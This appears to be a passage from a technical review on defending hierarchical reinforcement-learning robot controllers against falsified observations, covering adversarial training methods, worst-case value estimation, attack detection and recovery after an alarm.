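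Better learning signals may also give a single-level policy some of the benefits of adding a second level. Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual Advantage Fields* that HIQL still struggles on long and complex tasks. Their method scores each action by whether it moves the agent in a useful direction, and it improved results with both single-level and hierarchical policies. They did not test it with false observations.

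A fair test of the claim compares the hierarchy with a single-level policy that has the same observations, memory and training data, about as many parameters, and similar clean performance. The attacker should put equal effort into attacking each. If clean performance can't be matched, the tester should report the success rate under attack as well as the drop. A hierarchy that falls from 90% to 60% has lost more than a single-level policy that falls from 60% to 50%, but it still succeeds more often under attack.

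Training a single network to imitate the finished hierarchy would give a closer match. Its input must include the observation from the last decision step and the number of steps since then, because the hierarchy keeps its subgoal fixed between decision steps. If the network behaves like the hierarchy on unaltered observations and withstands the same attacks equally well, the division into levels probably doesn't protect the policy.

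## Training each level to withstand attack

Once the comparison shows which controller is weaker, the obvious repair is to train it on falsified observations, but this can ruin the policy if done carelessly. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial process, trained single-level PPO policies for the one-legged Hopper while an attack guided by the value function falsified the observations at half of the steps. The policies' average reward when tested without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. When the attack covered every step during training, the reward fell to 6, so the agent had learned almost nothing.

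### Penalizing changes in the action

SA-PPO, the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed instead, adds a penalty to the PPO training loss for how far a permitted falsification can move the action. The total variation distance in their bound on the damage is awkward to compute for continuous actions, so SA-PPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, which limits it:

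$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}}$$

For normally distributed actions with a fixed variance, the divergence is half the quantity that the maximal action difference attack maximizes. Each training update has four steps:

1. Run the policy and collect the states it visits.
2. For each state, search the permitted set for the false observation that moves the mean action furthest.
3. Add up the resulting divergences, multiply the sum by a weight κ and add it to the PPO loss.
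4. Update the policy to reduce the total.

If the worst false reading shifts a torque by 0.2 and the torque's standard deviation is 0.4, the KL divergence is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 and the total variation distance is at most 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the damage is useful only when that distance is below about 0.01, so the support for the penalty comes from experiments rather than the guarantee.

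The search in step 2 can use gradient steps with added noise or a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with simpler functions that enclose its output. The relaxation gives an upper limit on the change over the whole permitted set, so lowering that limit tightens the cap on the true change.

The effect on clean performance varies. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body observed through 376 numbers, SA-PPO raised the clean reward from 5,271 to 6,624 and the reward under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074. On HalfCheetah, in later tests, SA-PPO nearly halved the clean reward, from 7,117 to 3,632.

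Policies that pick the highest-scoring action need a different penalty:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the policy prefers in the true state. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every alternative by at least c throughout the permitted set. In Pong, the policy trained this way won every point under the ten-step PGD attack that made the undefended policy lose every point. The same formula should suit a high-level controller that scores options, because it widens the gap an attacker has to close. Nobody appears to have tried this.

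A penalty on change discourages the quick changes that some decisions require. In the ⊃-shaped corridor, the example controller shifts its subgoal by about 5.7 units over half a unit of travel at the corner. If training limited the slope to 3, that shift would take 1.9 units of travel, and the robot might head into the wall in the meantime. On Hopper, the heaviest penalty tested cut the clean reward to 1,436.

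### Training against a learned adversary

*ATLA*, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. It trains the attacker and the agent in turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the agent on falsified observations and update the agent with PPO.
2. Hold the agent fixed, let the adversary attack it and update the adversary.
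3. Repeat until training ends.

The agent's value estimates have to use the false observations too. When the researchers based these estimates on the true state during training, the results were worse.

Memory helps against a fixed adversary because earlier observations and actions can narrow down the true state when a single false observation may not reveal it. In the grid world where the attacker shifts the observed cell, a controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. For the simulated robots, the researchers used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory.

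The table gives their 2021 results for Hopper. They trained 21 agents with each method, attacked them all and reported the results for the agent with median robustness. The last column shows that agent's lowest average reward under six kinds of attack.

| Training method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 | 636 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 | 784 |
| Training against a critic-based attack | 2,755 | 291 |
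| SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| ATLA | 2,559 | 976 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| ATLA with memory and the SA-PPO penalty | 3,291 | 1,772 |

Training against the weak critic-based attack left the agent more vulnerable than no defence. The combined method did best, but it still lost 46% of its reward under attack, and its results had a standard deviation of 802 across episodes.

The penalty mattered much more on the four-legged Ant, which has 111 numbers in its observation. Under the strongest attack, ATLA without memory scored 33, SA-PPO scored 2,511 and the combined method scored 3,765. A learned adversary exposes poor long-term choices, while the penalty makes the network less sensitive to each input, which is very important for a controller with many inputs.

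### Estimating the worst-case value

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the long-term side with two bridges across a valley. The narrow bridge is shorter, but the wide one is the better choice in fog. A policy with perfectly smooth actions could still choose the narrow bridge. To choose well, the policy has to estimate how badly each route could turn out if its observations are false.

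WocaR, or worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, a 2022 method, makes this estimate without training an adversary. It learns a second critic, $Q_w$, alongside the ordinary one. For a deterministic policy, the second critic's target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat s' \in B(s')} Q_w\big(s', \pi(\hat s')\big)$$

As in the critic-based attacks, the false state affects only the action. A convex relaxation bounds the actions that a falsified state could cause, and a gradient search looks for the one with the lowest value. The policy then trains on a mix of the ordinary and worst-case values, plus a penalty on changes in its actions.

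Because WocaR never runs an attack in the environment, it needs less experience. On Hopper, Nakanishi and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps and an ATLA agent for 10 million. WocaR scored higher than ATLA with the penalty when there was no attack (3,689 versus 3,484), but lower under the strongest attack (1,575 versus 1,806).

These figures depend heavily on who trains and attacks the policy. Under the strongest attack, WocaR scored −637 on Ant in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, while *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports 1,830 with the same budget per observation. Engineers should therefore retest a defence on their own policy rather than rely on a published score.

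In a hierarchy, the high-level controller chooses a bridge and the low-level controller keeps the agent steady on it. This suggests training the high level with worst-case values or a learned adversary, and the low level with a penalty on action changes. This is inferred from single-level policies, and a level may well need both kinds of training.

### Why training against the strongest attacker can backfire

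*On the Tension* reports that training against only the strongest adversary lowered clean reward, relative to ordinary PPO, by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. Reward under the strongest attack rose in all four, for example from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah.

According to the researchers, the adversary makes many intermediate policies look bad, so gradient training gets stuck at a safe but poor policy before it reaches a better one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way. Their remedy, BARPO, keeps the ordinary training objective and also trains against an adversary that changes the action probabilities as much as possible without considering the return. On HalfCheetah, BARPO scored 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 under the strongest attack, while ordinary PPO scored 5,048 and −213.

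A simple calculation shows how often attacks must occur for a defence to improve average reward. The HalfCheetah policy trained against the strongest adversary outperforms ordinary PPO once attacks occur in more than about 74% of episodes. For BARPO, the threshold is about 6%. Where one fall could injure someone, a lower average reward may be acceptable even if attacks are rare.

Other recent methods also restrain the attacker during training. Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT, uses the fact that whatever the agent loses the adversary gains, so the agent's critic can also serve the adversary with its sign reversed. In one version, the adversary picks a false observation ŝ with probability proportional to

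$$p(\hat s \mid s)\, \exp\left(-\frac{V(s, \hat s)}{\tau}\right)$$

where p is a uniform distribution over the permitted set and V(s, ŝ) is the expected return when the true state is s and the agent acts on ŝ. Suppose one false reading would leave a return of 8 and another a return of 10. With τ = 1, the adversary picks the more harmful reading about 7.4 times as often, and with τ = 10 only 1.2 times as often. Another version mixes random false observations with the worst one that a gradient search can find.

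VALT works with off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience and so need fewer new steps. On HalfCheetah, VALT with the gradient search scored 4,647 under the strongest attack after 1 million steps, while ATLA with the penalty scored 3,504 after 10 million.

VALT was not the best defence in every environment. On Walker2d, a simple penalty with the same base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), scored 5,180 under the strongest attack, while the two versions of VALT scored 3,442 and 4,981. On Hopper, SAC with no defence scored 2,979, more than any of the defended PPO policies in the same tests. The choice of base algorithm can matter more than the defence, so a fair test compares a defended policy with an undefended one trained by the same algorithm.

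*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the size of each perturbation to the situation. A strong attack on a robot crossing a narrow bridge makes the task impossible, so the robot learns nothing, but the same attack in an open field is a useful challenge. At each state, the method estimates the return with no attack and under the largest attack, then picks the largest perturbation that preserves a fraction α of the difference. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave an expected return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

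The researchers fine-tuned a single-level HalfCheetah policy in this way for 30 million steps. Policies trained at one fixed attack size withstood attacks of that size but did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training on random attack sizes protected against a wider range, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better than random sizes both with and without an attack. The main comparison used a one-step gradient attack and three training runs, so it is weaker evidence than a test against learned adversaries.

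The best evidence from a physical robot comes from *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They trained walking and whole-body control policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. At each step, an adversary chooses whether to attack and, if so, how to perturb both the observation and the action. It is rewarded for making the robot fail and penalized by λ for each attack. Starting from trained policies, they alternated between updating the adversary and updating the policy.

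They compared the result with domain randomization, a common method that trains a policy on random disturbances. In simulation, policies trained that way succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances but in none under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attack. Because that attack was the same kind used in training, the 95.7% is little evidence of how the policies would handle other attacks. Attacking only at chosen moments during training also reduced performance without attacks less than attacking at every step did.

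On the physical robot, success in crossing sand rose from 73% to 90%. When following a dance, the robot trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one completed the full 120-second dance. These tests involved difficult terrain and movements, but no attacker falsified the robot's sensor readings. They show that adversarial training can benefit a controller in ordinary use, which makes the training easier to justify where attacks are unlikely.

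### Which level to harden first

No published study appears to have trained both levels of a learned hierarchy against false observations, or compared different orders of training them. The advice here is therefore inferred from how single-level policies behave and, separately, how hierarchies behave.

Hardening the low-level controller first is the safest default. The engineer trains it with falsified observations, on subgoals from the whole range that the high-level controller can issue, and then freezes it. Next, the engineer trains the high-level controller with the low-level one frozen, falsifying the high-level controller's observations at its decision steps. If the two levels share a sensor, the low-level controller should receive the same false readings during this stage, so that the high-level controller learns with the errors it will face.

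Even a robust high-level controller needs retraining after the low-level controller is hardened, because the hardened controller may move more cautiously. If the robot used to cover 4 units in a decision interval and now covers 3, it falls a unit short of each subgoal set at the old distance.

Hardening the high-level controller while keeping the skills fixed makes sense when tests of each level trace failures to the controller's choice of subgoals, or when the skills took substantial resources to train. However, each episode contains few high-level decisions to learn from. This approach also cannot repair a skill that fails when its own observations are falsified. The controller can only learn to avoid using that skill where failure would have serious consequences.

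Only training both levels together lets each adapt to the other's remaining weaknesses. For example, the high-level policy might learn to set shorter subgoals because they make the low-level controller much easier to protect. Joint training is also the hardest approach to stabilize, so a sensible compromise is to harden the levels in sequence and then, if the retest shows a need, fine-tune them together with small updates.

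### When each level changes the other's task

Even without an attacker, each level of a hierarchy has a moving-target problem because the other level is also learning. The low-level controller is part of the high-level controller's environment. When the low-level controller improves, the same subgoal takes the robot somewhere else, and the high-level critic's earlier estimates become wrong. When the high-level controller changes, so do the subgoals that the low-level controller practises.

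HIRO deals with part of this by relabelling its stored high-level experience, replacing each old subgoal with one that would make the current low-level controller likely to take the recorded actions. If an attacker was falsifying the low-level observations when those actions were taken, the program should calculate the likelihoods from the false observations, because the controller was responding to them.

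When the attacker also learns during training, its behavior changes along with that of the two controllers. Suppose it makes the robot cover only half the distance to each subgoal, and the high-level controller learns to compensate by setting subgoals twice as far away. Once the low-level controller has learned to resist the attack, the robot overshoots. The attacker may then target the high-level controller, whose return falls again for a different reason. The return alone doesn't show whether a controller's own choice, the other level or a new attack caused the drop.

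In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained skills against an adversary that chose which skill the agent had to use next. When they used MADDPG, a general multi-agent algorithm with a separate network for each agent, training was unstable and performance was poor. They attributed this mainly to each side's learning, which kept changing the other's environment. The adversary did not falsify observations, and there was no learned high-level controller, so the result supports only part of the argument.

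It should help to train one network at a time, freezing the others for many updates, and to start with a small attack budget. Having the adversary reuse the agent's critic, as in VALT, leaves one fewer separate learner. All of these measures need testing on a hierarchy.

### Skills that withstand the wrong dynamics

Two methods do train robust skills for hierarchies, but neither falsifies what the agent observes. Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, prepared options for errors in the model of how the world moves. One of their tasks was to balance a pole on a cart. The agent trained with a pole 0.5 metres long, but each update used whichever of five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres gave the worst predicted outcome:

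$$r + \gamma \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The minimum is over the transition rules p, and the agent always observes the true state s.

In a second task, a two-link arm had to swing upwards while the mass of one link varied. A deep network with a separate option for each task did worse as the pole length or link mass differed more from its training value, especially in the pole task. The robust version solved both tasks across the whole range. For a simpler controller with coarse features, Mankowitz and colleagues found that even the ordinary options handled longer poles, because small differences in movement seldom took the cart into the region of the wrong option.

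The method may still be useful against attacks that falsify only the low-level controller's observations. Such an attack changes where each subgoal leads, which to the high-level controller is a change in dynamics. Training the high-level controller on the worst outcomes that a misled low-level controller could cause might therefore teach it to leave more room for error. This application is untested, and it would not protect against false high-level observations.

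### Skills that withstand any sequence of subtasks

Jothimurugan and colleagues trained one skill for each subtask and let an adversary choose the order of the subtasks. In one of their two environments, a small simulated racing car had to drive along tracks built from five kinds of segment, such as a left turn or a sharp right. A skill trained only to finish its own segment may leave the car facing a wall, and the next skill cannot recover from that position. In the other environment, a robot had to leave each room through a specified exit.

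The method prevents this by changing the value of finishing. When the car completes a segment at state s, the value is that of the worst subtask that could follow:

$$V_{\text{end}}(s) = \min_{\sigma'} V(s, \sigma')$$

Suppose the car can finish a left turn near the wall or in the middle of the track. Near the wall, the next segment has a value of 9 if it is straight but 2 if it is a sharp right. In the middle, the values are 8 and 7. The worst-case rule compares the lower value at each position, so the skill learns to finish in the middle. The adversary doesn't require a separate network because the worst next subtask can be found from the skills' value estimates. During training, the program usually picks that subtask and sometimes a random one.

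The researchers tested the skills on sequences of up to 5 rooms and up to 25 track segments, with the order chosen either at random or by a search for the worst sequence. Their methods completed more subtasks than skills trained separately and than two general adversarial methods. Results were similar on random and searched sequences, probably because there were so few subtasks that random sequences often included the hard ones.

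The adversary is a reasonable stand-in for a misled high-level controller in one respect, because an awkward next subtask poses the same problem for the skill whether it comes from an attacker or the task. This training could therefore prevent failures in which an unexpected subtask leaves the robot unable to continue.

This training would not stop the robot from carrying out the wrong subtask. The car is rewarded for completing whichever segment comes next, so a robot trained this way would reach the wrong room more reliably if an attacker sent it there. The skills also receive true observations throughout training, and the adversary can switch subtasks only when the current one is complete, whereas a misled high-level controller that decides every k steps might switch halfway through a turn.

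The adversary is too strong in another respect, because it can pick any subtask, while an attacker with a small budget can only change decisions where the options' scores are close. Jothimurugan and colleagues allow the program to restrict the adversary's choices. A closer imitation of an observation attack would let the adversary choose only options scoring within 2Lε of the top score, where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the scores, and would let it switch options at any decision step. The tester would still have to attack the real high-level controller to learn how often such switches happen and how much they reduce reward.

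### Attacking the hardened policy again

Training one level to withstand attack can leave the other as the weaker target. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes without an attack, 40% when only the high level is attacked and 65% when only the low level is attacked. If training raises the 40% to 80%, an attacker limited to one level will switch to the low level, and the policy will succeed in only 65% of episodes. Attacking both levels at once may reduce its success rate further.

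The retest therefore has to cover both levels, including the one that training left alone, and it needs fresh adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester should:

1. Freeze the hardened policy and set aside the adversary from training.
2. Train new adversaries from several random starts against the high level, the low level and both, with shared and separate perturbations.
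3. Run the gradient and critic-based attacks again, with a newly trained critic.
4. Include budgets below and above the one used in training.
5. Measure clean performance, subgoal displacement and tracking error again, since hardening may have changed all three.

If the defence added a memory, the attacker's input should include the memory's contents, so that the attacker can plan a series of false readings that gradually corrupt them. If training penalised action changes, the tester should include some attacks planned over many steps, because small changes in the direction the attacker wants can still add up.

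One strong attack is not enough to test a policy, because another may lower its score further. In the Walker2d tests from *On the Tension*, a policy trained with the SA-PPO penalty scored 3,356 against an ordinary learned adversary and 2,775 against Robust Sarsa, but only 997 against PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, the most damaging attack on the VALT policy with the gradient search was a PGD attack guided by its own critic, which lowered the score to 4,647. None of the four learned adversaries lowered it below 5,216.

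If the retest shows that a different level is now the weakest, the engineer can harden that level and test again, keeping the earlier version in case performance without an attack falls too far. The policy is ready for the intended threat when its success rate and number of safety violations stay within the limits set before testing, even under the strongest attack at a realistic budget.

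## Detecting an attack and recovering while the policy runs

A policy that passed its retest can still face an attack it wasn't trained for, so it helps if the software can detect a problem during an episode and change what the robot does. A hierarchy already has a mechanism for this, since one of its controllers chooses what the other does next.

### A master policy that watches for disappointing results

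Havens, Jiang and Sarkar built such a system in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*. In their Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy, or MLAH, a high-level controller called the master switches between two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks. The sub-policies read the observation, which may be false. The master receives only two numbers, one for each sub-policy. Each number measures how recent results compare with the predictions of that sub-policy's value function.

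For a single step, this number is the advantage estimate

$$\zeta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose V is 10 for the observed state, the robot earns a reward of 1, and V is 9 for the next observed state. With γ = 1, the estimate is 0, so the step went as expected. If a false reading sends the robot the wrong way, the reward might be −1 and V for the next observed state might be only 6, which gives an estimate of −5. The master can use the estimate from one step or a weighted sum of estimates over a window of recent steps.

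Training works as follows:

1. Optionally, train the normal sub-policy with no attacks.
2. At every time step, or at set intervals, compute the two advantage estimates and let the master pick a sub-policy.
3. After a batch of steps, update each sub-policy on the experience it collected itself, and update the master on all of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the agent keeps learning.

The master policy is given no signal that an attack is under way, so the attack must be detected from the advantages, which are very noisy until the sub-policies have learned something.

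The method assumes that attacks come in periods while the agent is still learning. The attack sub-policy learns only from attacks, so if the first attack comes after training ends, the agent has nothing useful to switch to. The agent also detects attacks slightly late, because it must get a bad result first.

### What the bound promises

The analysis describes the timing of attacks with two probabilities. The next step is normal with probability m after a normal step and with probability n after an attacked step. The paper assumes n < m, which means that attacks tend to persist from one step to the next. It wrongly explains this assumption as normal steps being more common than attacked ones. With m = 0.5 and n = 0.1, the assumption holds even though the attacker is active 83% of the time.

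Let $V_0$ be the expected return in normal conditions and $V_1$ the lower return under constant attack. A single policy learns a value that averages the two conditions, which falls short of $V_0$ by

$$\delta_{\text{single}} = \frac{(1-m)(V_0 - V_1)}{1-m+n}$$

The normal sub-policy's shortfall is only $\delta_{\text{normal}} = (1-m)(V_0 - V_1)$. If m = 0.995, n = 0.005, $V_0$ = 100 and $V_1$ = 20, the single policy's value is 60 and the normal sub-policy's is 99.6.

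Havens and colleagues then adapt a known bound on how much one training update can hurt:

$$\hat R(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\tilde\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the new policy's return as predicted from the old policy's data, α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' actions, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, corrected for the shortfall. The normal sub-policy has a higher lower bound than the single policy if

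$$\hat\delta_{\text{single}} - \hat\delta_{\text{normal}} < C\,(V_0 - V_1), \qquad C = \left(1 + \frac{4\gamma\alpha^2}{1-\gamma}\right)\frac{(1-m)(m-n)}{1-m+n}$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the error in a policy's expected return rather than in the value of a state. The paper states the result for any C at least this large, but the proof needs equality. The proof also treats the value error as the same in every state.

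The result only ranks the lower bounds of two policies. It does not guarantee a return, and the policy with the higher lower bound may still earn less. It also assumes that the master recognises every attack.

### Results with a perfect master and a learned one

Most of the experiments replaced the master with an oracle with perfect information about whether an attack was under way. The attacks were random noise or random one-sided shifts, with no search for harmful directions. The table gives normalised returns, first during training with attacks and then in tests without any.

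| Attack timing | PPO, training | MLAH with oracle, training | PPO, clean test | MLAH with oracle, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| m = 0.995, n = 0.005 | 0.238 | 0.553 | 0.471 | 0.99 |
| m = 0.5, n = 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.948 |

Separate sub-policies help most clearly in the clean tests, because they stop the attacks from spoiling what the agent learns about normal conditions. They hardly help during training when attacks start and stop at random from step to step, as in the last row.

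The learned master appears in one experiment, a pole-balancing task that alternated 5,000 attacked steps with 10,000 normal ones. It started with two untrained sub-policies and learned to use one during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. On Hopper, even the oracle version did worse than ordinary PPO during attacks, though much better between them, so knowing about an attack evidently doesn't guarantee a good response to it.

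### How the two levels adapt

Lee, Havens and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the learned master more closely. Their agent had to reach the centre of a 21-by-21 grid. One attack mirrored its observed coordinates about the centre line, and another shifted them by more than half the grid. These are enormous falsifications by the standards of the attacks on robots and games. (Anyone rebuilding the environment should reverse the distance term in the printed reward, which as written pays the agent for moving away from the goal.)

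After 40 batches of clean training, the attacks switched on and off every 10,000 steps. A single policy's reward collapsed in each attack period. MLAH mostly stayed near its normal reward because the master switched to a sub-policy that had learned the reversed mapping from observations to actions. This sub-policy moved the agent right when the mirrored observation placed it to the right of the goal. Sometimes the master became unstable and the reward collapsed again, until the master had received enough poor rewards to recover.

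The sub-policies adapted too. In one run, the master kept choosing what the researchers had labelled the wrong sub-policy, but the reward stayed close to normal because that sub-policy had retrained for the conditions it was getting. By about the 300th batch, the roles had swapped and the choices matched the labels.

Lee and colleagues then shortened the attack interval in stages from 10,000 steps to 2. At long intervals, the median reward was above 150, but rewards occasionally collapsed. Below about 250 steps, rewards dropped and varied more, but the collapses became rarer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the master could no longer distinguish the two conditions, so both sub-policies converged on the same compromise. An attacker who knows this would attack in short bursts.

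### Can an attacker fool the master?

The advantage combines the reward with the values of two observed states, so an attacker who falsifies observations controls part of the master's input, but not the reward. Havens and colleagues argue that this makes the master very hard to fool, because the attacker would have to keep showing the agent states from which it expects equally bad rewards.

Simple arithmetic partly supports them. With γ = 1, the one-step advantages over an episode add up to the total reward plus the last observed value minus the first. If an attack lowers reward by 5 points per step, the attacker can keep every advantage at zero only by making each observed state look another 5 points better than it should. If values span 50 points, this works for ten steps. But the attacker could instead convince the agent at the start that it is in a low-value state. This produces one low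 advantage, after which poor rewards look normal.

Neither paper tested an attacker who tries to fool the master. Both kept the reward clean, and Lee and colleagues leave corrupted rewards to future work. A clean reward is hard to guarantee for a robot in use. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, assume that the agent has no separate reward signal at test time, and a robot that calculates its reward from its estimated position will calculate a false reward if that position is false. An attacker who provokes a switch and then stops is also untested. The sub-policy trained on mirrored coordinates would then walk away from the goal until the master switched back.

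### Checking that a subgoal is reachable

MLAH's sub-policies have no subgoals. In hierarchies where a high-level controller issues subgoals, software can compare each subgoal with what the low-level controller can do and with what happens next. Nobody appears to have tested such checks against false observations in a learned hierarchy, so the evidence here comes from agents that go wrong without being attacked.

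Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, trained an evaluator to predict how many steps the current policy would need to reach a proposed target. Its learning rule is

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

with D = 0 once the agent reaches the target and D = ∞ if the episode ends first. The output is a probability for each number of steps. If little of that probability lies within the next k steps, the software rejects the subgoal.

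The training data matter as much as the rule. An evaluator trained only on targets the agent reached does not learn to recognise impossible ones. So half of the training targets came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator that proposes subgoals. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) had already introduced LEAP, a method that estimates reachability from an ordinary goal-conditioned value function. Adding the new evaluator to LEAP made it choose far fewer impossible subgoals and improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

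During an attack, this check should stop unreachable subgoals but would pass wrong ones that the robot can reach. Keeping subgoals within the training range has the same limit. If the evaluator receives the false position, it also estimates reachability from the wrong place.

Impossible subgoals also occur without an attack. In one of the test environments, about 3% of generated targets matched no possible state and about 5% matched states the agent could no longer reach. At those rates, a controller making 50 decisions per episode would issue about four impossible subgoals. One rejection should therefore prompt a new subgoal, and only an unusual run of rejections should raise an alarm.

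### Checking progress towards the subgoal

If the low-level controller is working, the distance to the subgoal should shrink at roughly the usual rate. A stall suggests an attack on that controller or a subgoal it can't follow. A detour around an obstacle, a slippery floor or a heavy load can also cause a stall, so the expected rate has to come from ordinary runs that include such conditions. This check doesn't detect a wrong subgoal if the robot approaches it at the usual rate.

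The closest tests are on robot models without a learned hierarchy or an attacker. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, fitted a linear function that estimates what fraction of the task remains from a robot model's internal activations. Their monitor compares this estimate with the fraction expected at that step, based on the average length of successful runs, and raises an alarm when the lag passes a threshold. For example, if successful runs average 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100, so an estimate of 0.8 means the robot is 0.3 behind. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time, both in simulation and on physical robots. Since the activations are computed from the robot's camera images, a false image could corrupt the estimate along with the actions.

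*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors. One compares the overlapping parts of successive action plans and adds up the disagreements. The other uses a vision-language model to check, from a video of the run, whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught over 97% of failures. The engineer sets the first detector's threshold using successful runs, which caps the chance of a false alarm on similar runs at a chosen level. This guarantee does not cover missed failures, or runs under attack, which differ from the successful ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that combining detectors can raise the number of false alarms.

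The video check took 14 seconds on average with the model used. A high-level controller that decides twice a second would make 28 more decisions in that time. A distance calculation is instantaneous by comparison, which is an advantage of having an explicit subgoal.

Newer monitors are faster and more accurate in simulation. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of simulated failures with 3% false alarms, typically 10 steps after the failure began. On a physical robot at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful runs. These samples are very small, but the drop suggests that simulated results may not hold on hardware.

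### Checking that independent sensors agree

When the two levels use different sensors, each can check the other. Suppose the high-level controller gets the robot's position from a radio beacon and the low-level controller counts wheel turns. Over each decision interval, the software compares the distance moved according to the beacon with the distance according to the wheel count. An attack on the beacon alone produces a mismatch when it starts, and so does one that keeps moving the false position.

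This proposal is untested. The closest support is a general call by Franzmeyer and colleagues for better-protected observation channels. They also found that a detector that caught standard attacks nearly every time missed most attacks built to keep observations statistically normal. A second channel the attacker can't reach may therefore help more than a cleverer analysis of the first.

Wheel slip and radio dropouts would cause false alarms even with a sensible threshold. If the two measurements have typical errors of 3 and 4 cm, their difference has a typical error of 5 cm. An alarm set at 15 cm would go off by chance in only 0.27% of checks, but with 50 checks per episode, about one episode in eight would have a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 20 cm nearly eliminates these alarms but lets an attacker alter a measurement by more without being detected.

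An attacker who stays just below 15 cm per interval could still shift the estimated position by more than 7 metres in 50 intervals, so the software should also track the accumulated mismatch. Comparing distances moved cannot reveal a constant offset that was already present when the check began, and the check is useless if both controllers ultimately read the same sensor.

### Replanning before the option ends

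The high-level controller can also reconsider an option while it is running. Klissarov and colleagues describe a rule that interrupts option o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s), meaning that continuing is worth less than choosing again. With fixed options and exact values, interruption never lowers the expected return. In *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021), which involved no attacker, an agent in a grid of rooms used interruption to take shorter paths and earned reward at a higher rate.

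Like a shorter decision interval, interruption limits the damage from one false reading but not from an attacker who falsifies every reading. With k = 10 and no interruption, one false reading at a random step has a one-in-ten chance of affecting a decision, which can spoil ten steps. With a check at every step, the false reading always affects a decision but spoils only one step. The expected damage is the same, so interruption helps only against an attacker who can choose when to falsify the reading.

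In ordinary use, errors in Q make the controller drop good options. *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* (2016) allows a switch only when the loss exceeds a margin ρ, which should reduce needless switches but means tolerating slightly bad options. Wrong values can also prevent a needed switch. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives an example in which an option worth 0.75 starts with an estimate of 0, so the agent keeps running a worse option and never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

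### What to do after an alarm

No published study appears to have compared responses to an alarm in a learned hierarchy under attack. The table sets out the main choices.

| Response | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last trusted subgoal | Only the high-level input is suspect | The subgoal is out of date, or itself came from a false reading |
| Fall back to a safe skill | The low-level input is suspect | The skill depends on the falsified sensor |
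| Replan | A trusted reading is available | The new subgoal is as wrong as the old one |
| Hand over to a person or a second controller | The cause is unclear and there is time | The alarm comes too late |

Holding suits the high level best. Schott and colleagues point out that an agent can skip suspect observations only where it doesn't need to act on every one. A high-level controller can usually skip a decision while the low-level controller carries on. An alarm may come ten or more steps after the first false reading, so the current subgoal may already be based on false readings. The software should therefore keep several earlier subgoals and the time it issued each.

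A walking robot's low-level controller must act at every time step, but it could use a predicted observation when the received one is suspect. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) presents a defence that predicts the current video frame from earlier frames and actions, and raises an alarm when the policy would act very differently on the predicted and received frames. The prediction can then replace the suspect frame, though a long attack eventually contaminates the earlier frames it relies on. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) proposes cleaning the received observation instead. Both defences are for single-level policies.

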